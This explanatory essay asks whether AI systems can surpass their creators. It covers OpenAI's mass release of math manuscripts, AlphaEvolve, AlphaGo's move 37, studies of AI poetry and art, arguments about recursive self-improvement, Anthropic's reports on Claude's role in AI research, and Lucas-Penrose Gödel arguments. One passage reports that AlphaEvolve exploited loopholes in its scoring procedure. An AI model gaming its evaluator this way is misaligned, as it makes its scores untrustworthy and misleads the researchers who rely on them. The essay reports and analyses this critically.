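Lean proofs accompany about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Experts have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in two others. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

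Only three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, but readers could not have checked more than a few of the papers in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Some of the claims would be major advances if correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would imply a bound of 1/2, but no bound below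 1 had previously been proved, so 7/8 would be a large step. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims at the time of the release, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might have problems.

Outsiders have also disagreed about what the manuscripts are worth. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had sent them to him. A colleague of the Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Michael Douglas of Harvard University saw the release as the start of a new era for mathematics. A correct proof that nobody understands still settles the question, but it is less useful for the next one, because mathematicians often value a proof mainly for its method.

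The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, said its involvement did not validate the results. The panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing but not the prompts. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company had thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. If so, the model contributed more than the proofs, because choosing a good question is a large part of research.

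### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, resembles Ashby's chess player. People give it a starting program and a procedure for scoring any version of that program. Language models propose changes, the procedure scores the resulting versions, and the language models then make further changes to the best ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7² = 49. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by working through the algebra.

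Whether this was a record depends on the exact problem. In 1970 Abraham Waksman published a method that needs only 46 multiplications, but it works only if a × b always equals b × a. This holds for ordinary numbers but not for matrices, so Waksman's method, unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's, cannot be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix.

DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Only Google can check that figure, unlike the matrix method, which any mathematician can verify.

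Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, later used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It often matched the best known results and sometimes improved on them. But it was also good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring procedure, which people had to find and close before they could trust a high score.

### The enzyme dispute

Discoveries in biology often take years of laboratory work, and it can be hard to say who made them. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its AI model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

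If the group is right, the published literature is a poor guide to whether Claude's idea was new. Scientists may know something for years before they publish it, so a search of journals would find nothing and the AI's answer would look like a discovery, even if much of it came from the people asking the question. Claude may still have contributed something important, such as a connection the group had missed. Checking this would require comparing the group's earlier notes with a complete record of what it told Claude.

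Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first. This works reasonably well when rivals can't see each other's unfinished work, but less well when several of them discuss that work with a model whose owner also announces discoveries. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the Navier–Stokes dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Both disputes show that the AI's share of the work can remain unknown even when the result is correct and important, though neither shows that the AI did nothing.

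### Move 37

Experts can also misjudge work they know a machine produced. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players had generally avoided such moves so early in the game because they let the opponent secure too much territory along the side. One commentator, a professional of the highest rank, called it a very strange move, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took almost fifteen minutes to reply and eventually lost the game.

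AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, estimated the chance that a person would play the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its search favoured the move. This is a clear case of a system departing from the human play it learned from and doing well, although one win doesn't prove that the move was the best available.

In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. The program responded badly and lost. So an unusual move is not necessarily one that only a machine could find. But AlphaGo won the match four games to one, and professionals later studied its play and adopted some of its ideas.

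### Poems, fiction and pictures

Researchers usually evaluate AI art by asking people which works they prefer without telling them who made each one, because art has no equivalent of a final score. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The participants correctly identified whether a poem was written by a person or by ChatGPT 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people who did not know who had written the poems rated the imitations higher on most qualities. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

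Most of those readers were not experts, and experts' preferences can be very different. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages in which trained writers and AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors. When the models received only instructions and examples, readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human versions. When the researchers further trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the same kind of reader preferred the AI's versions for both style and quality.

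In an online test by the blogger Scott Alexander in 2024, about 11,000 people tried to tell human-made pictures from AI-generated ones. They answered correctly about 60% of the time, and the two pictures they liked most were by AI. Alexander had picked good AI pictures and left out those with obvious faults, so the test measured what an AI and a careful human editor could do together.

These studies are good evidence that AI can produce work that people enjoy, but much weaker evidence that it can produce great work. Participants read a poem or a few hundred words once, which favours work that is immediately clear and pleasant over work that rewards rereading. Whitman also wrote in a way that nobody had before, which a poem in his style can't do. By Boden's distinction, such a poem may be new in history in its words but not in its style.

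Artistic standards also change. Critics and audiences disliked many works that later generations admired, partly because those works changed what people looked for in art. Participants in a preference study can only apply the taste they already have, much as the Go commentators judged move 37 by existing ideas of good play. Go players could revise their judgement by studying who won, but the only test for a poem is whether people still read it in a hundred years, which is slow and unreliable, and no AI work is old enough to have faced it.

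### What observed cases cannot settle

A checked proof remains correct even if failures go unreported. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results such as the unit distance proof as "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. One sound example refutes the claim that machines can never go beyond what people had already worked out. But the loss from limiting machines depends on how often they succeed and how much each success costs, and a list of successes includes neither figure. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

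Hidden human help is harder to rule out. A complete transcript, such as those Epoch AI publishes for some of its runs, shows what people typed and which tools the model used, but not the source of an idea the model picked up in training. Testing models on open problems rules out a memorised solution, but not a partial one memorised from someone's unpublished draft.

It is also uncertain what people would have found without the AI, and this can't be tested now that a proof is public. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed that the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. By 2026 he and Martínez-Zoroa had developed most of a strategy for finding one, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on closely related problems, though with their own AI models. People might have solved the problem within a few years or stayed stuck on the smooth force for decades.

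If an AI system solves a problem that many able people had long failed to solve, that is better evidence that AI can surpass its creators than if nobody had tried the problem. Even then, it shows only that the machine solved it first, because a person might eventually have written any proof short enough for a person to read.

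## Whether AI systems can build better AI systems

AI might become better than people at designing AI, which might lead to recursive self-improvement. People often confuse three claims about this possibility. The first is that AI can help people build better AI, as any useful software might. The second is that AI can build better AI without people. The third and strongest is that each improvement speeds up later ones enough to keep progress accelerating, even if nobody adds more researchers or computers. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because a company could automate all its research and still find each improvement harder to make than the last.

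### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, he concluded, and leave human intelligence far behind. He therefore considered the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

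A machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at design, by definition. But the definition only requires the machine to surpass any one person, and large teams design AI systems. A machine could be a better designer than each member of a team and still be worse than the whole team. Good could answer that people can copy a program, so one such machine could soon become thousands.

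The step from better machines to an intelligence explosion is weaker, because Good doesn't show how much better each machine would be than the one before. Von Neumann's automata could build something more complex than themselves if someone supplied a better plan, but Good's machines would have to find the better plans on their own. If each plan is harder to find than the last, the machines might keep improving without an explosion.

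### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to identify exactly what Good's conclusion depends on. He distinguished human-level AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from greater-than-human AI, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence, in his sense, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

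1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI soon after.
3. If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence soon after.

It follows that there will be superintelligence. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He added "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

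To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Anyone who accepts Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems will reject this premise.

The second premise holds if people produce human-level AI by a method they can easily improve. Some methods don't meet this condition. For example, parents produce human-level intelligence, but they can't produce geniuses by getting better at reproduction, and emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning procedure, and Chalmers thought that even an emulated brain would help people find a method they could improve.

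The third premise relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let I be a system's intelligence and D the intelligence of the best system it can design. Give people the number 0 and the first machine more intelligent than people the number 1, and let δ be the ratio I₁/I₀. Since people designed machine 1, D₀ is at least I₁. By the proportionality thesis, D₁ is at least δ times D₀, so

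D₁ ≥ δD₀ ≥ δI₁

Machine 1 can therefore design a machine δ times as intelligent as itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, so after n generations intelligence is at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1 and superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough.

Chalmers considered three ways the thesis might fail. Human intelligence might be close to the highest level possible, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or there might be diminishing returns, which he took most seriously. He replied to all three that it would be surprising if evolution had just reached an upper limit, and that small differences between people can make a large difference to what they design. He wrote that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This comparison gives the thesis some support,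 but it concerns one exceptional person who built on other people's mathematics. It doesn't show that each gain in intelligence reliably leads to another of the same size.

The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. If a score doubles with each generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the same series of machines looks explosive on one scale and steady on the other. Chalmers admitted that for almost any measure on which the argument works, there is another on which it fails. He therefore restated the argument without referring to intelligence. The new version needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. If programming ability exploded but the ability to cure diseases did not rise with it, the argument would hold for programming, but medicine would gain little.

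### Chollet's objection and the replies

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet disputed Good's conclusion, arguing that no person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. He accepted that civilisation might one day do so, because it combines billions of brains with books, computers and science. But he expected that the resulting AI, like a person today, could help design better AI but not produce it alone.

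He supported this with evidence about very intelligent people. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes his claim that people with an IQ of 170 are no more likely to have a large impact in their field than people with an IQ of 130. He argued that if more intelligence made people proportionately better at solving problems, the most intelligent people would be solving problems that nobody else could.

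Chollet also pointed out that many systems already improve themselves. Better manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots, and money earns more money. Such systems don't grow explosively, because other parts of the process become bottlenecks. Science is the system most like self-improving AI, and he thought it had progressed at a roughly constant rate, with physicists achieving about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

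Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts such a process, responded in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but nobody could have inferred from this that people would never reach the moon. He also argued that one system can sometimes do more than a civilisation. People had developed the theory of Go over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days.

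AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to Chollet's argument from human history, because it disproves the general rule that no single system can outdo a civilisation. But it doesn't show that a single system could do so in AI research. Go has exact rules and an easy test of success, whereas designing AI often requires experiments on expensive computers, and researchers may disagree about what the results mean.

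Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed most directly about whether human brains limit the speed of AI research. Chollet thought they never had. Yudkowsky imagined making AI researchers think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might be about 50 times faster, partly because the researchers would choose smaller experiments. If they didn't change their experiments, a fiftyfold gain would require thinking to take up about 98% of research time today, which seems too high for a field where people often wait for computers.

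Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human institutions and noted that the world economy had grown exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but argued that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make further progress. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, which physicists now use for simulations. The dispute depends on how much a gain in AI's abilities speeds up the next gain, which none of the three measured.

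Some of Chollet's evidence is now out of date. In 2017 he could fairly describe AI systems as highly specialised in tasks such as playing Go or sorting pictures. By 2026 the same general-purpose models were writing software and proving theorems. Companies also run them in large groups, so a comparison with one brain no longer fits. But building these models took people, computers and earlier research, as he expected, and his point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on how specialised the systems are.

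### The arithmetic of repeated improvement

Suppose a system starts at 100 points on some scale of ability and its first redesign adds 10. If each later gain is half the last, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches

10 / (1 − ½) = 20

The system approaches 120 points but never reaches it. If the gains are percentages instead, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, they compound and the limit is about 121 points.

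If a system starts at 100 points and every redesign adds 10, it reaches 200 points after ten redesigns and 600 after fifty. If the first redesign adds 10 points and each later gain is 10% larger than the last, growth accelerates, and the system reaches about 259 points after ten redesigns and about 11,700 after fifty.

Diminishing returns can still add up to a large total. Suppose a system scores 100 and its first improvement adds 10 points. If each gain is 90% of the last, the total gain approaches 100 points, which would double the score. If each is 99% of the last, the total approaches 1,000. The total can even grow without limit while the gains shrink. If the nth gain is 10/n points (10, 5, 3⅓, 2½), the total eventually passes any number, although it would take more than 12,000 generations to add 100 points. To show that machines will stay near the human level, Chollet would need to show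 both that returns diminish and how quickly.

The time each generation takes matters too. At six months each, the 49 generations in the example of Chalmers's argument would take about 24 years, and at two years each they would take 98. If faster machines designed their successors faster, the intervals would shrink. Chalmers quotes an essay from 1996 in which Yudkowsky imagined computing speed doubling after two years, then after one, then after six months. The intervals add up to only four years however many doublings there are:

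2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete. But faster cycles can matter even when returns diminish. If the total gain approaches a limit of 20 points, faster cycles won't raise it past 20, but they will bring it close to 20 sooner.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines these factors in a model of a whole development system, including the people in it. The outcome depends on how much a gain in ability raises research productivity, how much harder further gains become, and how long an improvement takes to lead to better research. A new AI system may be excellent at research, but it can't speed up work on the next one until developers have tested it and put it to use.

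### What AI already contributes

Machines have long helped to build better machines. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an essay by Magnus Vinding, points out that engineers in nearly every field depend on programs that do calculations no person could do. It cites the chip maker Intel as an organisation that already improves itself, and notes that such improvement has produced continued growth but hardly an abrupt explosion. It is therefore unsurprising that AI helps to build better AI, and knowing this is not very informative unless someone can measure how much it helps.

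Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports on its own models and staff. The company gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

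If the figures are right, this is strong evidence of superhuman skill at one step of AI research. The step suits machines because timing and checks show whether each change helped. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so nobody should expect real models to train 52 times faster as a result.

A large gain on one step may also do little for the whole process. If a step takes up 10% of a project and becomes 52 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 11% faster:

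1 / (0.9 + 0.1/52) ≈ 1.11

If the step takes up 90% of the project, the whole project becomes about 8.5 times faster. Even an infinite speedup of that step could not make the project more than ten times faster, because the other 10% would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

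Estimates of the overall effect are much less certain than the test result. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much AI had increased their output, and the median estimate was about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

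### How much of the work still needs people

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can run a research project itself. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents a problem Burns and colleagues had studied, training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed and tested their own ideas, recovered 97%. They worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people in a 40-hour week, and the computing cost about $18,000.

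People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules that defined success for the agents. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The experiment shows that AI can do most of a well-defined research project without help, but gives little evidence that AI can decide which projects are worth doing.

To test judgement more directly, Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Researchers can't tell during a project which kind of moment they are in, so one who always followed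 the model would avoid some mistakes but might also give up many good ideas.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, and collaborates if it does large parts of the task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

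Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research Anthropic measured, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Neither the number of agents nor the share of tasks they lead shows how much of the company's progress they produce. The tasks Claude leads may be the easier ones, and only Anthropic can check the internal records behind the index. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* says the announcement does not make clear how close the company thinks it is to a model that builds its successor by itself.

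A sceptic could therefore say that people still do the most important part, choosing the problems. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, AI could greatly speed up research without ever choosing a good problem. But people would still limit the pace, increasingly so as the rest of the work got faster.

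### Whether the process feeds itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, criticise Good for assuming that an explosion must follow once machines can design better machines. They replace his argument with a condition that researchers could in principle measure. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. Let C be the ability of AI models, and Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve A.

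Efficiency can affect its own growth in two ways. Past progress may make further progress harder or easier, whoever does the research. Greater efficiency also produces more capable models, which help to find more improvements. The model measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The total is

E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.4% and raises ability by 0.5%. If a 1% rise in ability raises the rate of improvement by 1%, E is 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9. If a 1% rise in ability raises the rate of improvement by 1.4%, E is 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.1.

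When E is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth slows down. When E is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the percentage growth rate itself rises, and the process feeds itself even with a fixed number of researchers and computers. In a simple version where A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, values of ½, 1 and 2 for E give very different futures:

| Years | E = ½ | E = 1 | E = 2 |
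|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | no value: A becomes infinite at year 10 |

The first two paths are hard to tell apart even after nine years, so a few years of rapid progress would not show which one AI is on. Real computers have physical limits, so the simple model must break down before its value becomes infinite.

In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, so they have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. This supports Chollet's view of ordinary science. Whether AI is different depends on the second effect, in which better models speed up research.

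Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores the overall ability of AI models, to estimate how much improvements in AI speed up AI research. They calculated that the process would become self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on gains reported by AI engineers, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would multiply productivity by about 2.4, while the threshold requires about 4. The estimate is rough and relies partly on the kind of reports that Anthropic says are too optimistic. But the figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

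Faster progress doesn't show that the threshold has been passed. Anthropic cites estimates by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long a person would need to do them. This length had been doubling about every seven months and now doubles about every four. But AI companies also added researchers and computers during this period, and either could have produced some of the speedup. To separate these causes, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

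Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down also depends on the scale used to measure it. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The second year's gain was about seven times as large as the first year's in minutes, but smaller in doublings (3 compared with about 4.5). Three models are too few to establish a trend.

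Even if AI progress starts to speed itself up, the acceleration may not last long. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists computing, energy, data, hardware, the pace of experiments and human decisions among the possible limits. AI companies already use much of their computing for experiments. If better models need more experiments to make use of their ideas, the supply of chips could slow progress. But useful AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips, which creates another feedback loop.

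AI could also get better at improving AI without improving as much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Chalmers had raised the same possibility, but he thought better designers would at least be better at creating systems with other abilities. Some of those abilities would still take time to test. Anthropic points out that even a more intelligent system can't observe what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

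## Whether the logical limits of machines are also limits of people

In the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, mathematicians proved that some tasks are impossible for any computer, however fast. If people can do any of these tasks, at least one logical limit on machines is not a limit on people. Otherwise, the same limits apply to both.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten obviously stops and one that counts upwards forever doesn't, but other cases are much harder. Suppose a program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Anyone who could tell whether the program ever stops would know whether the conjecture is true, and mathematicians have not yet proved or disproved it.

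The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

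The proof shows that no single machine can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. It does not identify a particular program whose behaviour no machine can predict. For example, a machine that answers "it stops" to every question will be right about every program that stops.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had published a related result about formal systems in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms (starting assumptions) and rules of proof so exact that a machine can check every step. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

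Gödel found a way to turn statements about a formal system into statements about numbers. In a simple code, the symbol 0 might be numbered 1 and the symbol = numbered 2. The formula 0=0 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone can recover the formula by splitting 90 into its prime factors. Proofs have numbers too, so a sentence of arithmetic, G, can in effect mean "this system cannot prove G".

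If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true. This gives Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truth about whole numbers unproved. His second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

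A stronger system can fill a particular gap in a weaker one. The philosopher Peter Koellner gives an example in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018). Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of whole numbers, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on without end.

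The halting problem also shows why such gaps exist. Suppose a formal system proved only truths and could prove that any program that never stops will never stop. A machine could then find out whether a program stops by running it while searching through the system's proofs. Eventually either the program would stop or the machine would find a proof that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which no machine can do, so no such system exists.

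### From Turing's reply to Lucas's argument

In 1950 Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection, that results like these reveal a weakness in machines that the human mind does not share. He imagined giving a machine a description of another machine and asking whether that other machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. If the two machines are related in a certain way, the first will answer wrongly or never answer.

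Turing replied that people had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He accepted that people feel superior when they catch a machine in a mistake, but he thought they make too many mistakes themselves to attach much importance to that feeling. He also thought that someone who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once.

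The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to supply the missing proof in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). He argued that any machine has a fixed number of basic operations and starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, the machine can't prove its own Gödel sentence. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do.

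An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but Lucas answered that this makes a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. The engineer could also add a rule that produces Gödel sentences forever. Since the rule is finite, a person can take it into account and find another sentence that the new machine cannot prove.

Lucas thought Turing's point about outdoing all machines at once was irrelevant. Anyone who claims that the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and Lucas only needed to find a fault in that machine. He was not trying to show that minds are superior. He accepted that machines would outdo people in many other ways, and called the question that a machine cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial".

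So even if Lucas is right, very little follows about what machines can achieve. A machine that can't produce its own Gödel sentence might still find every cure and every proof that people care about. Lucas also allowed that people might one day build something complex enough to answer questions about its own Gödel sentence, though he would call it a mind and no longer a machine. On this view, logic does not prevent people from making something as intelligent as themselves.

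### Why the argument fails

The usual reply to Lucas is that he overlooked a condition in Gödel's theorem. Let S be a formal system that supposedly describes everything a person can prove in arithmetic, and let G be its Gödel sentence.

1. Gödel's theorem shows that if S is consistent, then G is true.
2. S can prove this conditional statement too, so knowing it gives the person no advantage.
3. To conclude that G is true, the person must also establish that S is consistent.
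4. If S is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. If S really describes everything the person can prove, the person can't prove it either.

Lucas therefore has to show that people can establish the consistency of any system that might describe them. This is easy to believe of Peano arithmetic, which mathematicians understand well, but much less plausible in general. Koellner shows why by adding the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the zeta function, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, Peano arithmetic can disprove it, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the system's axioms are true, so the system is consistent. To know whether this system is consistent, a person would therefore have to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

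A system that described a whole human mind would also be far more complicated than Peano arithmetic. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people might never understand it well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. They might well help write the sentence down, but someone would still have to establish that the system was consistent.

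In 1961, Lucas argued that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they drop when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He also thought that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think, but having to assume it does not make it true. Mathematicians once relied on a natural-seeming theory of sets that turned out to contain a contradiction. Lucas acknowledged that example and expected people to repair such a theory once they found the fault, but they would have been confidently wrong until then.

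The philosopher C. H. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He is known for applying the same reasoning to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Nobody would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else, which suggests that a machine's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence may not reveal much about its intelligence either.

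### Penrose's new argument

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended an argument much like Lucas's. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he added a second argument that does not require anyone to examine a complicated system and see that it is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered the second argument much more interesting.

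Suppose a mathematician knows that a formal system F captures all her reasoning, and that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. She can infer that F is sound, and that it stays sound if she adds the true statement "I am F" to it. The enlarged system, F′, is therefore consistent, so she can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though it contains everything she used to reach her conclusion. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the assumption that a formal system captures her reasoning.

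Chalmers blamed the mathematician's certainty that she is sound, because that certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine. The contradiction comes from a sentence that means "I do not believe this sentence". If she believes it, it is false and her reasoning is unsound. Since she is certain that she is sound, she concludes that she does not believe it. But that is what the sentence means, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself.

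Penrose accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but held that they can correct these mistakes and that what they find "unassailably" true after careful checking is true. Critics doubt that anyone can reliably tell which results are unassailable. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians did not discover the error in his proof until 1890.

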